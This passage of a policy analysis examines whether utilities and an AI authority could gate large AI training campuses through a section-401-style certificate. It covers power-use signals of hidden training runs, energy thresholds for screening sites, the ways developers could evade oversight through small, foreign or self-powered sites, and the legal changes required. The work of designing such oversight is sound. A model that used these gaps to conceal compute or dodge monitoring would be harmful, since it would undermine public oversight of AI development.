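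If the developer doesn't report it, a training run of 10²⁷ operations could finish on half the campus in about 46 days. Power use might reveal the run, because chatbot traffic tends to fall at night while training draws power steadily. But customers' overnight batch jobs also keep power use steady, so the authority could treat the pattern only as a reason to ask for logs. If the logs showed an unapproved run, the authority could withdraw the certificate, and the utility would then have to disconnect the whole campus, including the half serving customers.

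Section 401 offers only limited help with a change like this. A construction certificate normally also covers a later federal operating license, but the state gets 60 days to object if the facility, the water or the rules have changed. An owner who hid relevant changes from the state can't rely on the construction certificate for the operating license, which would be a good rule to copy. If no operating license is required, the state can review the facility before it first runs, and the federal agency may suspend the permit if the state expects a violation. Once a facility is running, section 401 itself provides for suspension only after a court finds a violation. An AI law would need a power to reopen the certificate whenever the use changes.

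### Which objections a certificate answers

The certificate deals with most of the objection about expertise. A clerk at the utility can check that the document is genuine and covers the right site, and the country needs one group of skilled evaluators instead of 51. That group would still have to choose a pass mark.

Dividing the work this way also removes much of the mission creep, because a utility commission would have no AI safety goal to neglect in favor of rates. It would still have some extra work, such as deciding who pays for a substation that the utility has already built if the authority then refuses the certificate. Commissions are used to this kind of problem, and a minimum bill like Saline's would put most of the cost on the developer.

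But the certifier can also stray beyond its mandate. When Washington State refused a certificate for a coal export terminal in 2017, its reasons included train traffic and air pollution as well as water. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, says some states have "weaponized" certificates for reasons "completely unrelated to water quality". In comments that the California Attorney General published on the proposed rule, state attorneys general answer that states have exercised this authority for decades. An AI authority could face a similar accusation if it held up a campus over lost jobs or electricity bills, so Congress would have to list the dangers the authority may consider.

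A list can also be too rigid. If an AI authority could change a certificate only with the developer's consent, as EPA's new rule provides for water, it couldn't add a condition after evaluators discovered an ability nobody had thought to test for. EPA and the courts have changed the rules for section 401 five times since 2020, counting December's rule, according to the history in Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Section 401 Water Quality Certification*. Congress did not amend the section itself for any of those changes. The rules for an AI certificate would be just as exposed to a change of administration.

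The timing objection still applies, though less strongly. By the time a campus needs its operating certificate, two or three years after the power contract, the authority can inspect a real building, but that building may last for decades and a model takes months to train. If the authority moves its review closer to each training run, it gets better information, but the utility becomes less useful to it because the campus already has power. The utility's refusal is most useful against a developer that has ignored the authority from the start and needs a new connection.

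Developers could also evade oversight by using small sites, foreign sites or on-site power. A utility can't withhold power from a campus that never connects to the grid, so a certificate would have to cover the site's own power plant as well. The state air agency might then have to wait for the certificate before issuing a permit.

Political pressure would shift to whoever signs the certificate. A governor who wants a campus now has to win over a commission, a permit office and sometimes a township, each of which decides part of the question. Section 401 gives the signer some protection, because a state environmental agency doesn't work for the president and FERC can't overrule its refusal. A federal AI authority would lack that protection from the president, though it would be safer from governors.

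### Delay and blame

Dividing the decision also creates two new problems. First, the authority could block a campus without refusing it. An official who refuses has to give reasons, which the developer can challenge in court. An official who is afraid of approving a dangerous site, or who dislikes the company, could leave the application undecided while the developer loses millions of dollars a day. On the Klamath, the delay suited both the states and the applicant but harmed the tribe downstream. The developer of a new campus would have strong reason to complain, so a long delay would be less likely to go unnoticed.

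A strict deadline solves this, but as with a license, a president could then get every site approved by default by understaffing the authority. Or the authority could refuse every application it had no time to finish, which also delays the applicant. EPA's rule also uses a single checklist for every request, so that a state can't delay the start of its review by asking for more documents. That is sensible for water, where the relevant facts are well known, but AI evaluators may not know what to ask for until they have begun testing.

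UA.News' *EPA limits states' authority to block pipelines*, citing The Hill, reports that BAAJA, the new permitting law, stops states from refusing a certificate if the applicant could modify the project to comply. Under such a rule, the authority would have to work out a fix for each unsafe site, though the developer would know what it had to do.

The other problem is deciding who is responsible if something goes wrong. In June 2017 a fire in Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block, killed 72 people. It spread through combustible exterior panels that had a misleading certificate from a private product-approval body. The manufacturer, the certifier and the local council's building inspectors had each relied on, or could blame, somebody else. A public inquiry reported in 2024 that the manufacturer had concealed test results, the certifier had not been rigorous, and the inspectors had failed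 to do their own job.

After an accident involving a certified AI campus, the developer could point to the certificate, the authority could blame the developer's incomplete information, and the utility could say it only checked the paperwork. Congress could limit this blame-shifting by stating in advance that a certificate is no defense for a developer that causes harm, and that a utility is not liable if it relied on a valid one. Without that protection, the utility's lawyers would tell it to investigate the AI systems itself.

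### Passing on data about large sites

In the weakest version, infrastructure agencies only tell the AI authority what they know about large sites, such as the location, owner, contracted megawatts, start date and monthly energy use.

Infrastructure agencies will soon know more about data centers. BAAJA's section 2114 requires new reporting on data center load, according to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), which described the bill before the Senate passed it. The reporting covers AI training, AI inference, cloud hosting and cryptocurrency mining alike, so a list based on it might not show which sites train models.

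Energy figures would help the authority decide where to look. With Blackwell chips and lower-precision arithmetic, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes roughly 28 gigawatt-hours. A site that averaged less than about 13 megawatts over three months would have used less energy than that, so it could not have finished such a run by itself in that time without much better chips. The authority could rule out most of the country's data centers and ask the rest for their computing logs. It would have to lower the threshold as chips improved.

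The authority would also have to add up the loads of sites that work together. Another part of the bill, which protects other customers from costs, applies to loads of 20 megawatts or more and counts several sites under common ownership or control as one, according to Legal 500. An AI law could borrow that definition to catch a developer that splits its training among its own small buildings. The definition would miss a developer that rented the same amount of computing from four unrelated cloud companies, so the authority would also need the names of major tenants.

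Passing data to the AI authority would delay nobody, so governors and utilities would have little reason to oppose it. The authority could also use the data to check developers' own reports. But the data would map the country's most important AI sites and their tenants, which would interest foreign spies. The data also could not stop a training run, so its value depends on someone having the power to act on it. No federal body can currently compel a developer to explain its logs merely because its power use looks suspicious.

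### The legal changes required

Section 401 works because a dam needs a federal license, which the state can block by denying its certificate. The Congressional Research Service finds no universal federal requirement for data centers, so Congress would have to create a federal approval that the AI authority could block in the same way.

Congress couldn't order state utility commissions to enforce the certificate, because the Supreme Court has held since the 1990s that Congress may not make state officials carry out a federal program. It could instead forbid utilities to supply a covered site that has no certificate. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would add a section on managing large loads to the Federal Power Act, and such a ban could go there. The bill's findings mention grid reliability, national security, affordable power and American technological leadership. National security might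 cover a model that helps someone build a weapon, but a court would have a stronger basis for that conclusion if Congress said so.

| Version | Who would act | Legal change |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate before any large campus gets power | Congress | Create the authority, ban utilities from supplying uncertified sites, and cover on-site power plants |
| The same within one state | State legislature | Name a state certifier and add its certificate to the conditions for electric service |
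| Certificate for campuses on federal land | President and land agencies | None to start, if existing leasing powers allow the terms, but a statute to make them last |
| Data sharing only | Congress or state legislatures | Let agencies ask what a site is for and give confidential customer data to the AI authority |

The state version would be open to challenge if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its current limits on state AI rules. The federal-land version has to include the certificate in the lease or permit from the start, because BAAJA restricts the government's ability to withdraw permits later. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports that some Democrats object to this restriction because it binds future administrations.

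Data sharing needs the smallest change, but a federal statistical agency that collects the figures under a promise to use them only for statistics generally can't hand them to a regulator. Congress would have to allow the transfer from the start or have the AI authority collect the data itself. The authority could also satisfy the Paperwork Reduction Act more easily, since questions about training runs would be part of its own job.
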